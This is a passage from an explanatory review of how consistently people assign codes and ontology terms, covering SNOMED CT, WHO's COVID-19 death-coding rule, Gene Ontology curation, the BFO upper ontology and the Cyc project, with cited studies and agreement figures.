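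Training doesn't always improve agreement. *Applying the behaviour change technique (BCT) taxonomy v1* tested a course in a different field, which taught people to label the techniques that health programmes use to change behaviour. Average agreement between trainees, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.50, a rise that could have been due to chance. The number of agreements rose significantly for one technique (demonstrating the behaviour) and fell significantly for two others.

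### Search tools and shorter lists

Software can affect agreement even when it makes no suggestions. In a 2006 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, cited by Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues, three physicians coded with two SNOMED CT browsers. Their rate of full agreement differed by nine percentage points between the browsers, although the physicians and the terminology were the same. People can't choose a code they never see, so some apparent disagreement about meaning may come from differences in search results.

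Another option is to give coders fewer codes to choose from. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* describes how a Swiss research team did this. The team asked four colleagues to list the diagnoses they needed for their research, each at the broadest level still useful to them. It then added common diagnoses and merged or dropped codes that were redundant or never used, which left 105 codes. Two physicians without further training in coding applied these to almost 27,000 lines of text from patients' records.

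Agreement was high for most of the codes, but the study has no measurement from before the short list, so it can't show how much the list helped. The physicians agreed less about the leftover categories, whose limits depend on what the rest of the list covers. Kappa was about 0.75 for "other diseases of the respiratory system" and 0.74 for other diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue, compared with 0.99 for disorders of blood fats and 0.95 for asthma. The physicians also agreed less often on whether a line contained a diagnosis at all, at 93% of lines compared with at least 98% for every other code.

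A short list of codes loses detail. The Swiss code for back problems, "dorsopathies", covers everything from scoliosis to ordinary lower back pain. Agreement on it was high (kappa 0.93), but researchers can't use it to study scoliosis.

### A rule that decided what a COVID-19 death was

An instruction can also fix a meaning. In April 2020, WHO told countries to attribute a death to COVID-19 if the illness was consistent with it, unless there was a clear alternative cause that could not be related to the disease, such as an injury. Coders were not to attribute these deaths to a pre-existing condition such as cancer. These instructions overrode the ordinary ICD-10 rules for selecting the underlying cause.

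*COVID-19 as cause of death* (Harteloh, 2025) applied both sets of rules to all 51,288 Dutch death certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19, excluding deaths from external causes such as accidents.

| Rule | Share of certificates attributed to COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| WHO's special rule | 93.7% |
| Ordinary rules, looking only at the chain of causes in Part I | 76.2% |
| Ordinary rules, also considering other diseases in Part II | 49.1% |

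For example, a certificate might list respiratory failure due to COVID-19 in Part I and dementia in Part II. Under the special rule, the underlying cause is COVID-19. The ordinary rules give the same result if the coder considers only Part I. If the coder also considers Part II, they give dementia, on the reasoning that the person would not have died of the infection without dementia. The same reasoning underlies Iris's selection of dementia over pneumonia, but the Dutch coders did not apply it.

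The special rule assigned 48,042 deaths to COVID-19, and the full ordinary rules assigned 25,173. The two gave the same result on 55% of certificates. Only the special rule selected COVID-19 on 22,980 certificates, and only the ordinary rules did on 111. If one team of coders applied the special rule and another the ordinary rules, both without error, coders would always agree with their own teammates but would disagree with the other team on almost half the certificates.

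The 49.1% depends on a judgment Harteloh made. The ICD-10 manual lets certain diseases in Part II take priority over pneumonia, and Harteloh also let dementia, diabetes, chronic lung disease, stroke and cancer take priority over COVID-19. Without that extension, the ordinary figure would be closer to 76%. Harteloh did not measure whether coders agreed more often under one rule than the other, though they have less to decide under the special rule.

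Both figures are correct under their own rules. WHO wanted to monitor the pandemic, so its COVID-19 rule includes people who died with the disease as well as those who died from it. The ordinary rules are meant to identify the point at which treatment or prevention could have interrupted the chain of events leading to death. Harteloh argues against making an exception for COVID-19 because it disturbs the statistics for other diseases, mainly dementia and chronic lung disease. A drop in recorded dementia deaths in 2020 could come from the new rule rather than from fewer people dying of dementia.

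### Uniform answers and better answers

Rules and suggestions can make people give the same answer without making that answer more accurate. Suppose two people each choose the right code for 70 of 100 items, their errors are independent, and they rarely choose the same wrong code. They will agree on about 49 items. If both instead always accept the suggestions of a tool that is right on 70 items, they will agree on all 100 but still be right on only 70.

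Following the tool also removes the benefit of a majority vote. If the three people worked independently, at least two would be right on about 78 items, so a majority vote would be more accurate than any one of them. If all three follow the tool, the vote is right on 70. Independent errors can also cancel out in the totals, as they largely did for circulatory deaths in the two German offices, while a shared error shifts every total in the same direction.

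Sometimes coders only need to be consistent. The Unified Medical Language System has one code for "antidementia drug" and another for "antidementia agents", which mean the same thing to a doctor. Neither is more accurate, but a computer comparing two databases will miss the match unless everyone picks the same one. In other cases, coders agree because they have dropped some of the meaning. After the training, all three students in the German study coded "informed written consent" as "informed consent". This is close enough for most purposes, and Varghese and colleagues accept it, but the code doesn't record that the consent was in writing. Varghese and colleagues did not assess whether codes were correct, because they considered the students experts.

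Trials of newer software have the opposite gap, because they measure accuracy but not agreement. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) had 15 people with coding experience each code 20 discharge summaries, half of them with a tool that suggested five to seven codes. The tool roughly halved the time spent on long summaries. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long summaries and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The results for short summaries are consistent with anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 25. The reference standard came mainly from one senior coder, so the accuracy scores may partly reflect closeness to that person's habits. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 13-week trial with ten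 certified specialists in Taiwan, also found that AI suggestions saved time, while accuracy stayed about the same.

To test whether a rule or tool improves answers, researchers need to measure both agreement and accuracy, and to judge accuracy against a standard that does not come from the same rule or tool. The results of the Chinese exam covered both, but the team that ran the training also supplied the reference answers, so high accuracy shows that people learned what they were taught. A panel of outside clinicians is more independent. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, such a panel judged whether SNOMED CT codes captured the meaning of diagnoses in hospital letters. It found automatic codes acceptable in about 90% of cases, even though human coders came closer to the reference standard. But if a panel accepts two competing codes, its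 judgments do not show which convention to adopt.

Facts that the coder did not use can also help check whether the codes are valid. The Swiss database also contains prescriptions and laboratory results, so researchers could test whether patients coded as having type 2 diabetes take drugs for it or have high blood sugar. A new rule that raises agreement has improved validity if the codes also match these facts better. If the match stays the same, coders have probably just converged on a convention.

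Researchers could test a suggestion tool by planting some wrong suggestions among the right ones. People who use the tool to think more carefully should reject most of the wrong ones, while people who defer to it will agree on them. Written rules, including the rubrics some developers give to raters of AI answers, could be tested by giving them to people who did not help write them. Vikström and colleagues did not do this, so their 83% may depend on an understanding between two colleagues that other people would not get from the written rules.

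## Formal definitions in SNOMED CT and whether they settle coding

Another way to help coders agree is to define the codes more precisely. The logical definitions in SNOMED CT let software work out what a code implies and whether two codes mean the same thing. Such definitions would solve most of the problem if coders disagreed mainly because the same meaning can be written in several ways.

### How software reads a definition

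The definitions use description logic, a family of formal languages for defining a class of things by its relations to other classes. These languages are deliberately limited so that a program called a classifier can work out the consequences of hundreds of thousands of definitions in a reasonable time.

Ceusters and Pengput, in *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders*, give the full definition of concept 312104005, a cancer of the bile ducts. In plain notation, it is:

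cholangiocarcinoma of biliary tract = disease, with

- associated morphology: cholangiocarcinoma (a type of abnormal tissue)
- finding site: biliary tract structure

"Associated morphology" and "finding site" are attributes, which link one concept to another. The equals sign means that a disease is a case of this cancer if and only if it has that tissue in that place.

The definition lists only one parent, "disease", but the classifier infers two closer ones, "malignant tumour of biliary tract" and "malignant adenomatous neoplasm" (a cancer of gland-like tissue). It infers the first because a malignant tumour of the biliary tract is a disease with a malignant growth in the biliary tract, and cholangiocarcinoma is a kind of malignant growth. Every patient with code 312104005 therefore has a malignant tumour of the biliary tract, so a search for such tumours will include them.

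But SNOMED CT doesn't formally define "disease", its other top-level concepts, or the attributes. The definition therefore relates this cancer to other concepts but gives a coder no criteria for deciding who has it. Ceusters and Pengput add that clinicians who pick a code from an on-screen list see only its name.

### Defined and primitive concepts

A concept is fully defined (SNOMED International now prefers "sufficiently defined") if its definition distinguishes it from every similar concept. Otherwise it is primitive, meaning that its parents and attributes are true of it but would also be true of other things.

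The classifier can infer a primitive concept's parents, but it can't infer that another concept is a subtype of it. Cornet, Nyström and Karlsson, in *User-Directed Coordination in SNOMED CT*, found an example in the July 2012 release. "Clinically significant macular edema", a swelling at the centre of the retina, had "clinically significant diabetic macular edema" as a synonym, but it was not a subtype of "diabetic macular edema". Adding diabetes to its definition would not have corrected this, because "diabetic macular edema" was primitive, so someone would have had to enter the link by hand.

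In 2006, about 85% of concepts were primitive, meaning not fully defined, according to Vikström and colleagues. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* reports that the share had fallen to 60% by January 2026. Progress has been uneven, and only about 15% of "observable entities", such as the colour of a nail, are fully defined. Some concepts must remain primitive, because each definition uses other concepts and the chain has to end somewhere.

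### Testing whether two expressions mean the same

Software can compare two post-coordinated expressions by reducing each to a normal form. It replaces every fully defined concept with its definition, and repeats this until only primitive concepts remain. It then adds the details that the coder supplied, merges overlapping groups of attributes, and deletes any value that a more specific one makes redundant. If the two normal forms are identical, the expressions are equivalent. If they differ only because some parts of one are broader, that one subsumes the other, as "pneumonia" subsumes "bacterial pneumonia".

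For the emergency appendectomy, the ready-made code and the assembled one both reduce to the same normal form, "removal of the appendix, with a laparoscope, as an emergency." Software could compare codes by their normal forms until July 2019, when SNOMED International extended SNOMED CT's logic. According to SNOMED International's *normal form transformation*, this comparison is no longer reliable, and users should run a classifier on the expressions instead.

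Either method can fail if the definitions have gaps. SNOMED CT had no code for "acute infective gastroenteritis due to Norwalk virus", so Cornet and colleagues considered three ways to assemble one.

| Expression | Parent in the normal form | Tissue change in the normal form |
|---|---|---|
| Viral gastroenteritis due to Norwalk-like agents, with a sudden onset or short duration | Infective food poisoning | Inflammation |
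| Acute infective gastroenteritis, caused by norovirus | Disease | Acute inflammation |
| Both ready-made concepts together | Infective food poisoning | Acute inflammation |

A doctor would take the first two expressions to mean the same illness, but the software classifies them as not equivalent, with neither subsuming the other, because the first has the more specific parent and the second has the more specific tissue change. A general rule that any inflammation with a sudden onset is an acute inflammation would remove one of these differences. To remove the other, someone would have to decide whether every norovirus infection of the gut counts as food poisoning.

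### The three companies' codes in normal form

*Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding* (Andrews, Patrick and colleagues, 2008) applied this test to the three coding companies' codes for the 319 research items. Comparing each pair of companies on every item gave 957 comparisons. The researchers first had to edit the codes so that their software would accept them.

The two companies that matched best had equivalent codes for 33% of the items. In each pair of companies, the software could relate about half of the codes, mostly because one subsumed the other.

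Even in normal form, the codes from the two companies that agreed most differed on two thirds of the items. Most of the codes would have become identical if the companies had mainly been writing the same meaning in different notations, so notation was not the main reason they disagreed.

The test can't show how many of the remaining differences came from gaps in SNOMED CT. Most concepts were primitive at the time, and a primitive concept can't be equivalent to any combination of other concepts. Two companies that meant the same thing could easily fail the test, as the gastroenteritis expressions do, so 33% probably understates how often the best pair agreed in meaning. Repeating the 957 comparisons with the current release would help measure the effect, because many more codes should now be equivalent if gaps were the main problem.

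Gaps are a less likely explanation where one code subsumed the other. In those cases, one company had usually recorded more detail, which suggests that the companies followed different coding conventions.

Andrews and colleagues conclude that variation between coders using the same terminology "appears inescapable", and they call for clearer and perhaps simpler rules. Their conclusion is too strong, because the companies had little guidance on what to code, while the Swedish pair who wrote rules as they went along reached 83% agreement using SNOMED CT.

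### Faults in the definitions

A definition can also be wrong. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Rector, Brandt and Schneider checked a set of commonly used SNOMED CT concepts for two practical projects. They found that SNOMED CT did not classify heart attacks as ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood. It classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen too. They concluded that they could not rely on the hierarchies for their projects without substantial changes.

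Most of the errors were systematic. For example, if the definition of diabetes gives the pancreas as its site, and the pancreas is in the abdomen, a classifier must infer that diabetes is a disease of the abdomen. Few doctors would accept that conclusion, even though it follows logically.

The errors in anatomy are related to how SNOMED CT represents body parts. Ceusters and Pengput explain that each body part has three concepts, such as "heart structure", "entire heart" and "part of heart", and the first is the parent of the other two. This lets the classifier treat parts as if they were subtypes, but whoever writes a definition has to choose the right concept each time. Coders also have to choose, and Cornet and colleagues point out that "heart" alone is a name for both the structure and the entire organ.

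Because the errors are systematic, correcting one definition can repair many others. Rector and colleagues spent less than three person-months on their preliminary review and estimated that a small team could check the whole set of common concepts in under two years. SNOMED International has since corrected at least one of the errors. The *Ischemia* page of its 2026 editorial guide includes heart attacks in ischaemic heart disease.

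Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how such faults affect searches. Medical experts had confirmed that certain links between concepts were missing or wrong in the September 2023 US edition. For each link, the researchers searched the health records of about seven million Americans and counted the patients found before and after correcting it.

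| Search for | Fault | Patients found | Patients found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of knee | Missing link from osteoarthritis of knee | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Superficial injury of pelvic region | Missing link from abrasion of pelvic region | 4 | 4,616 |
| Traumatic blister | Missing link from infected traumatic blister of trunk | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Dissecting aneurysm of cerebral artery | Wrong link from dissection of cerebral artery | 345 | 5 |

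The search for arthritis of the knee found only 7% of the patients it should have, because one link was missing. Broader searches missed a much smaller share. Combined, the searches for "arthritis of knee" and every category above it still found 97% of the patients. The blister example shows that some faults hardly matter.

These errors are separate from disagreement between coders. Even if every coder correctly chose "osteoarthritis of knee", a researcher searching for arthritis of the knee would still miss those patients.

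Near-duplicate concepts cause disagreement. Vikström and colleagues had to match the ICD-10 category "congenital malformation of digestive system" to a SNOMED CT concept. SNOMED CT had separate concepts for "congenital anomaly" of the digestive system, the digestive tract and the digestive organ, and the Swedish translation of ICD-10 used the word for "organ". It was also unclear when SNOMED CT used "anomaly" and when it used "abnormality", "deformity" or "malformation". Two careful people could therefore choose different codes that were both good matches.

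The people who write SNOMED CT's definitions have conventions too. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* counted 852 patterns in how they combined parents and attributes. Much of this variety is legitimate, since an operation and a scan need different attributes, but some came from differences in style, such as omitting or repeating an attribute.

### Why post-coordination is hard in practice

In post-coordination, coders write part of the definition themselves. The German students who used it had an alpha of at most 0.16 on such items, and Cornet and colleagues give several reasons why it is difficult.

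SNOMED CT gives coders many choices. Its rules allow 16 kinds of attribute for clinical findings and 23 for procedures, and each can have many possible values. For the insertion of a feeding tube through the wall of the stomach, a coder could replace "insertion" with any of its subtypes, many of which make no sense for a feeding tube. An older project called GALEN tried to prevent such combinations. It had about 280 general constraints and 23,000 specific ones, including one that restricted fractures to bones, so that nobody could record a fractured lip. SNOMED CT had only general constraints.

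Inconsistent definitions can also make searches miss patients. Cornet and colleagues tried to translate a diabetes eye examination form, which had separate tick boxes for the right and left eye, into SNOMED CT. SNOMED CT already had an examination finding of clinically significant macular oedema for each eye, but only the one for the right eye was a subtype of diabetic macular oedema. A clinic that used these codes and then searched for diabetic macular oedema would have missed patients with the condition only in the left eye.

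### What the formal structure has achieved

SNOMED CT removes much of the disagreement over words. Its November 2022 release linked almost 1.5 million terms to 358,723 concepts, or about four terms per concept. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", for example, share the code 22298006. In the ASSESS CT guideline, Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues give the example of a driver who "blacked out", which is coded as syncope, a concept that has "blackout" as a synonym.

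The hierarchy also lets a researcher search for a whole class of conditions without listing every code. If the missing link were added, one search for "arthritis of knee" would find 660,907 patients, including those whose records list only "osteoarthritis of knee". The search can also cover records that use other coding systems if their codes are mapped to SNOMED CT, and Hao and colleagues had maps for 98% of ICD-10-CM codes.

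Searching by class can make up for some disagreement between coders. If one coder records osteoarthritis of the knee and another records arthritis of the knee, a search for the broader concept finds both patients. The three companies' codes were therefore more useful for searching than the 33% suggests, because one code often subsumed the other. The searcher still has to decide what belongs in the class. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* notes that some researchers want gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, to count as diabetes and others do not.

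A concept keeps its number in every language, so the ASSESS CT team could compare annotations of Swedish and English texts code by code. The numbers also let researchers follow a concept from one release to the next. Hao and colleagues took 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in releases from 2015 to 2022 and found that 368 had been repaired by the September 2023 edition. SNOMED International usually records a reason when it withdraws a concept, but old records still contain the code, and some withdrawn codes had two or more meanings and have no exact replacement.

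Formal definitions should also let software detect contradictions, but SNOMED CT's definitions are too simple for this. To detect a contradiction, software needs a statement that excludes something, such as "nobody has both diabetes and prediabetes". SNOMED CT's logic can't express negation, and its disorder definitions contain no exclusions. Ceusters and Pengput hope that a richer logic will let software warn a doctor who records prediabetes in a patient with diabetes. For now, SNOMED CT defines even "congenital complete absence of left upper limb" without negation, using the left arm as the finding site and a code for failure to develop.

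Software is better at finding missing links. One program that Hao and colleagues describe compared concepts' names and existing links, then proposed 3,228 links to add. A physician checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed 89. If the sample is typical, the program found almost 2,900 missing links, although a person still has to check each proposal.

### Concepts or things in the world

Researchers also disagree about what a code stands for. In 1998, James Cimino, a physician who works on medical computing, published an influential list of requirements for medical vocabularies. One requirement, "concept orientation", was that each code should have exactly one meaning and each meaning only one code. Cornet and colleagues think SNOMED CT meets most of Cimino's requirements.

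The philosopher Barry Smith and the physician Werner Ceusters argue that codes in a vocabulary should stand for types of things that exist, not for concepts. They object that concepts depend on how people think, which may vary between doctors, while a tumour is in the patient whatever anyone thinks of it. Cimino replied in 2006 that a vocabulary can include both concepts and types of existing things. Medical records need codes for some things that may not exist, such as a suspected pneumonia that turns out to be something else.

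Ceusters and Pengput use an ontology that separates abnormal tissue (a disorder) from the resulting tendency to harmful processes (a disease) and from the events that follow (a disease course). SNOMED CT uses "disorder" for all three. It also classifies every disorder as a clinical finding, which its manual describes as the "active acquisition" of information. Taken literally, this would make cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts, an act of gathering information. Another group has proposed reading the code for this cancer as "having a cholangiocarcinoma", but Ceusters and Pengput reject this because it departs from the plain meaning of the name.

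Both theories have some implications for agreement between coders, though neither is about how coders behave. If Cimino is right, removing ambiguous names and duplicate codes should improve agreement, and the near-duplicates in the Swedish study support this. The realist distinctions seem less likely to help coders. Ceusters and Pengput themselves say that a surgeon and an ontologist discussing a patient are talking about the same tumour, and that its ontological type is irrelevant to the surgeon. Requiring coders to choose between the tissue, the disease and its course would add another possible source of error. The distinctions may be more useful in software that checks records after coding.

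Both sides predict that coders will agree less about leftover categories such as "other diseases of the respiratory system". Cimino opposed these categories because their meaning changes whenever someone adds a new code to the list, and realists hold that "other" is not a type of thing. The Swiss physicians did agree less about such categories than about asthma, but that result doesn't favour either theory. A fairer test would have two groups code the same records, one using a list that follows Cimino's principles and the other using a list that follows the realists'.

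Such a test might show little difference if the hard cases are about degree. Fewer than one in ten thousand of SNOMED CT's disorder definitions use the attribute for severity. A coder can't use the hierarchy to decide whether a "modest" anaemia is mild or moderate.

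## Formal ontologies outside clinical coding: Gene Ontology, upper ontologies and Cyc

Other formal ontologies besides SNOMED CT also leave borderline cases to their users. An ontology is made up of axioms, logical statements that relate terms to one another but do not determine which cases in the world the terms apply to.

### How two people can accept the same axioms and disagree about a patient

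Logicians explain this gap with the idea of a model. A model of a set of axioms is any way of assigning things to the terms that makes every axiom true. In *Formalizing Ontological Commitments*, Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta (1994) propose specifying a vocabulary's intended meaning by restricting its models. Each added axiom can rule out some unwanted models. But they point out that an ontology usually has many more models than the intended ones, which match what its creators had in mind.

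Suppose that two doctors, Ana and Ben, accept these axioms:

- Every condition is either a disorder or a normal variation, and never both.
- Every disorder impairs a function of the body.
- No normal variation impairs a function of the body.

Ana and Ben see an 80-year-old man who has a broken hip, is left-handed, and has kidneys that filter blood more slowly than a young adult's but about as fast as those of other men his age. Ana compares his kidneys with a young adult's and calls the slow filtering a disorder. Ben calls it a normal variation because he compares them with those of other 80-year-olds, and neither judgment contradicts an axiom.

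The axioms also allow much stranger answers. Each of the three conditions can be a disorder or a normal variation, as long as "impairs" applies to exactly the conditions that "disorder" does. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models, including one in which left-handedness is a disorder and a broken hip is not. The doctors could add an axiom defining impairment as working less well than normal, but then they would disagree about what "normal" means.

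One reply is to tie the definitions to examples or tests. If the doctors add that a broken hip is a disorder and left-handedness is not, only two of the eight models remain, Ana's and Ben's. The doctors can then use a test to decide between those two. Doctors commonly diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimated filtration rate stays below 60 for at least three months. If Ana and Ben both adopt this rule and the man's rate has been 52 for a year, both will record a disorder, even if Ben thinks the rule is wrong for old people.

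This reply works well where a measurement is available. Criteria that rely on an interview, like those for depression in the DSM-5 field trials, leave more room for judgment. Examples are limited in a different way, because they cover only the cases listed. *Formal Ontologies and Information Systems* distinguishes an ordinary relation, which holds between things in one situation, from a conceptual relation, which covers every possible situation. Ana and Ben could agree about every patient now in their clinic and still have different concepts of a disorder, and the difference would show only when a patient came in whom they classified differently.

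### The Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a vocabulary for describing what proteins do, which biological processes they take part in, and where in the cell they are found. Curators, biologists trained for this work, read research papers and link each protein to GO terms. They must check a term's written definition before using it, and they record which paper supports the link and what kind of evidence the paper contains.

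*An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (Camon, Barrell and colleagues, 2005) measured how consistently three curators chose GO terms. Each curator picked ten papers at random from those they had already annotated and gave them to a colleague, who annotated them without seeing the original terms. GO had about 18,000 terms at the time. The two curators chose the same term in 39% of cases, and in 19% one chose a broader or narrower version of the other's term. In the other 43%, one curator's term was neither broader nor narrower than any term the other had chosen.

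The three curators then reviewed all the terms together. They judged 94% correct but found that a curator working alone had recorded only 72% of the valid terms, so most of the disagreement seems to have come from omissions. One paper can show that a protein does several things, and proteins in the larger set that these papers came from averaged nine terms each.

A rough calculation supports this. If two curators each independently find 72% of the valid terms, then 44% of the terms that at least one of them finds will be on only one list. This is close to the 43% that Camon and colleagues reported, assuming they counted each distinct term once. The 94% may also be too high, because the curators were judging their own work.

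The variation did not worry Camon and colleagues, who teach curators to record only what they feel confident about. That confidence depends on how well each curator knows the paper's subject. Later curators can add a missing GO term, so an omission matters less than in clinical coding, where a missing diagnosis may change what a hospital is paid.

### Curators who describe anatomy

Dahdul, Manda and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation of phenotypes using ontologies*, studied a harder task. Three curators translated 463 short descriptions of anatomy, taken from seven studies of vertebrate evolution, into ontology terms. A curator would translate "sclerotic ossicles: greatly enlarged", for example, by combining the term for these small eye bones with the term "increased size". Where no single term existed, curators had to assemble one, much as clinical coders do in post-coordination. All three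 had at least a year's experience and followed a shared written guide. An earlier paper from the same project, *Evolutionary Characters, Phenotypes and Ontologies*, describes one-to-one training and workshop experiments to find out why curators diverged.

Even so, only 26% of the comparisons between curators were exact matches. For "lateral pelvic glands, absent in males", one curator described a gland at the side of the pelvis without mentioning males, another described a gland that is part of a male, and the third described a male that has such glands.

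Dahdul and colleagues also gave partial credit for related answers, using two measures. The first was the Jaccard overlap between the sets of broader terms that cover each annotation, which averaged 54%. The second scores the most specific term that covers both annotations as −log *p*, where *p* is the share of all annotations that fall under that term. The score is close to zero for a term that covers nearly everything and rises as terms get rarer. The curators reached 80% of the maximum on this measure. Both figures are on the high side because a curator could write several annotations for one description and only the best match counted.

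(When Dahdul and colleagues cite the GO study, they swap its 19% and 43%, which makes the GO curators look much more consistent than they were.)

Having more information did not significantly change how much the curators agreed. In the first round they saw only the descriptions. In the second they could also read the original papers and anything else they liked, and each of them changed their annotations for more than half of the descriptions. Perhaps the papers did not contain what the curators needed. *Incentivising use of structured language in biological descriptions* reports variation of up to 40% between curators on one project and identifies vague wording in the original descriptions as a key cause.

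The three curators then discussed their answers and agreed on a reference standard. For six of the seven original studies, the authors ranked five versions of the annotations without knowing where each came from: the reference standard, one from each curator, and one from a computer program. They ranked the reference standard first for 21 of 55 descriptions, when chance would give 11. Its average rank was 2.55, where 1 is best, against 2.62, 3.02 and 3.15 for the individual curators. The authors therefore judged the consensus hardly closer to what they had meant than the best single curator's annotations.

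### Why biologists could use the terms anyway

Biologists often look at thousands of genes at once, and this work does not require every gene to have all its GO terms. Suppose a researcher finds 300 genes that are more active in a tumour than in healthy tissue. If 5% of all genes have the term "cell adhesion", about 15 of the 300 should have it by chance. If 60 have it, the tumour has probably changed how its cells stick together. If curators had missed a quarter of the cell-adhesion genes at random, the researcher would find about 45 where chance predicts about 11, still four times as many.

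Near misses do little harm either, because GO, like SNOMED CT, groups narrower terms under broader ones. Non-random omissions are a bigger problem. Camon and colleagues prioritized proteins involved in disease, so a researcher could find a link to a well-studied process partly because curators had paid more attention to that process.

GO also spread quickly because curators did not have to read a paper for every protein. They matched existing keywords and protein families to GO terms once, and software then copied the terms to every protein with that keyword or in that family. By March 2005, this had given GO terms to 69% of the records in UniProt, a protein database covering more than 85,000 species. The copied terms were often broader than those a curator would have chosen, but curators who checked 44 proteins found that 91% to 100% of the terms were correct, depending on the method.

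### Sorting the world into its most general categories

An upper ontology defines the most general categories, such as object, process and quality, so that ontologies on different subjects can fit together. The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is one of the most widely used in biomedicine, and it takes the realist approach that Smith and Ceusters defend. One test of whether precise definitions are enough to make people agree is whether BFO's own experts can apply it without much trouble.

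In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (2018), Stevens, Lord and colleagues asked eight contributors to BFO to classify 46 familiar things connected with travel. Each item came with an example sentence, such as "I like drinking a beer with my pizza", and the experts chose from a list of BFO's most specific categories. On average, they rated their knowledge of BFO at 4.6 out of 5.

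The experts chose the same category as the researchers only 51% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement within a group after correcting for chance, was 0.52. On average, an item received 2.65 different answers, and the most popular one got 69% of the votes.

| Item | Researchers' category | Experts' most popular answer | Experts who agreed with the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Object | Object | 8 of 8 |
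| Tourist | Role | Role | 8 of 8 |
| Dining | Process aggregate (a collection of processes) | Process | 1 of 8 |
| Clubbing | Process aggregate | Process | 0 of 8 |
| Holiday location | Spatial region | Site | 0 of 8 |
| Flood plain | Spatiotemporal interval | Site | 0 of 8 |

The experts and the researchers knew equally well what happens in a nightclub. The researchers thought that each dancer was in a separate process, while the experts probably thought of the whole evening as a single process. Stevens and colleagues conclude that people need a clear procedure for cases like this.

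No expert agreed with the researchers on nine of the items, and seven of those concerned regions of space or of space and time. One expert explained that a holiday resort can't be a spatial region because BFO's regions stay fixed while the Earth and everything on it move through them. The researchers acknowledge that they may have been wrong here. Some of the wording was also unclear. One expert noted that "beach" could mean the sand or the area.

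The choice of items makes BFO look harder to apply than it is in everyday use. The researchers picked about two items for each category, even the rare ones. Six of the 23 categories appear in fewer than 1% of the biomedical ontologies that Stevens and colleagues checked. Leaving out the 12 items for those categories raises agreement with the researchers from 51% to 63%, which is still low for people who helped to build the system. Tiredness may also have lowered the scores, because everyone answered the questions in the same order and many of the hard ones came late.

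### Cyc and common sense

In 1984, Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a much larger project meant to give computers common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of its axioms: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then, Cyc's staff had written about a million such axioms by hand. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the total at tens of millions, after 2,000 person-years of work.

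The staff looked for axioms in what writers assume their readers know. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member would write "horses have heads" in logic and then generalise it as far as seemed safe, perhaps to "animals have heads". Nearly all of Cyc's axioms are true only by default, with exceptions stated separately.

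At first, Lenat's team tried to put everything into one common pool, with as little dependence on context as possible. That didn't work well, because even simple facts depend on assumptions. For example, "You can usually see people's noses" is false in total darkness. The team therefore divided Cyc into contexts, or microtheories, each with its own assumptions. Cyc can name some Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer in its real-world context that there are none. When a new axiom seemed to contradict an old one, software alerted the staff, who could put the two in different contexts. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

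Contexts would also let Cyc hold both Ana's and Ben's meanings of "disorder" without contradiction. The standard of comparison would be a young adult in one context and people of the same age in the other. But when a new record contains the word "disorder", someone or something still has to choose the context. Cyc's rules for reasoning about contexts are axioms too, and somebody has to decide how they apply to the record.

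### What people used Cyc for, and how well it did

Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for Cyc's help. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors at the Cleveland Clinic were to find patients for clinical studies by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is a heart operation).

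Another project with the clinic started from statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain ran from a mutation, through a protein and a chemical reaction, to weak bones. This chain also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' data. Lenat and Marcus do not say how often such predictions were right.

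In the best measured evaluation, which began in 2002, three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. One of the teams was from Lenat's company, Cycorp. The teams' systems then answered 100 new questions modelled on an American exam for college credit, and three chemistry professors marked the answers. Most of the professors gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness, about the level of an average human candidate. Cycorp's system came slightly behind the other two overall, and some of its explanations were more than 16 pages long. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the evaluation found no measurable benefit from the extra knowledge.

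The systems in that test couldn't read the questions, so each team spent two weeks translating them from English into its own formal language. The teams therefore had to decide which formal terms fitted each question. The score doesn't measure how consistently different people would have made those decisions.

Lenat had expected Cyc to start collecting knowledge in the mid-1990s by reading and machine learning, but in 2023 he and Marcus still described a system that people built axiom by axiom. They acknowledge that its knowledge is often too shallow or narrow, that its grasp of ordinary language is often too weak, and that it is often too slow. In a footnote, Lenat adds that Cyc's general-purpose reasoning program had failed to finish in time on more than a million requests in a row, so the team "quietly" turned it off. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised programs, such as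 one for balancing chemical equations.

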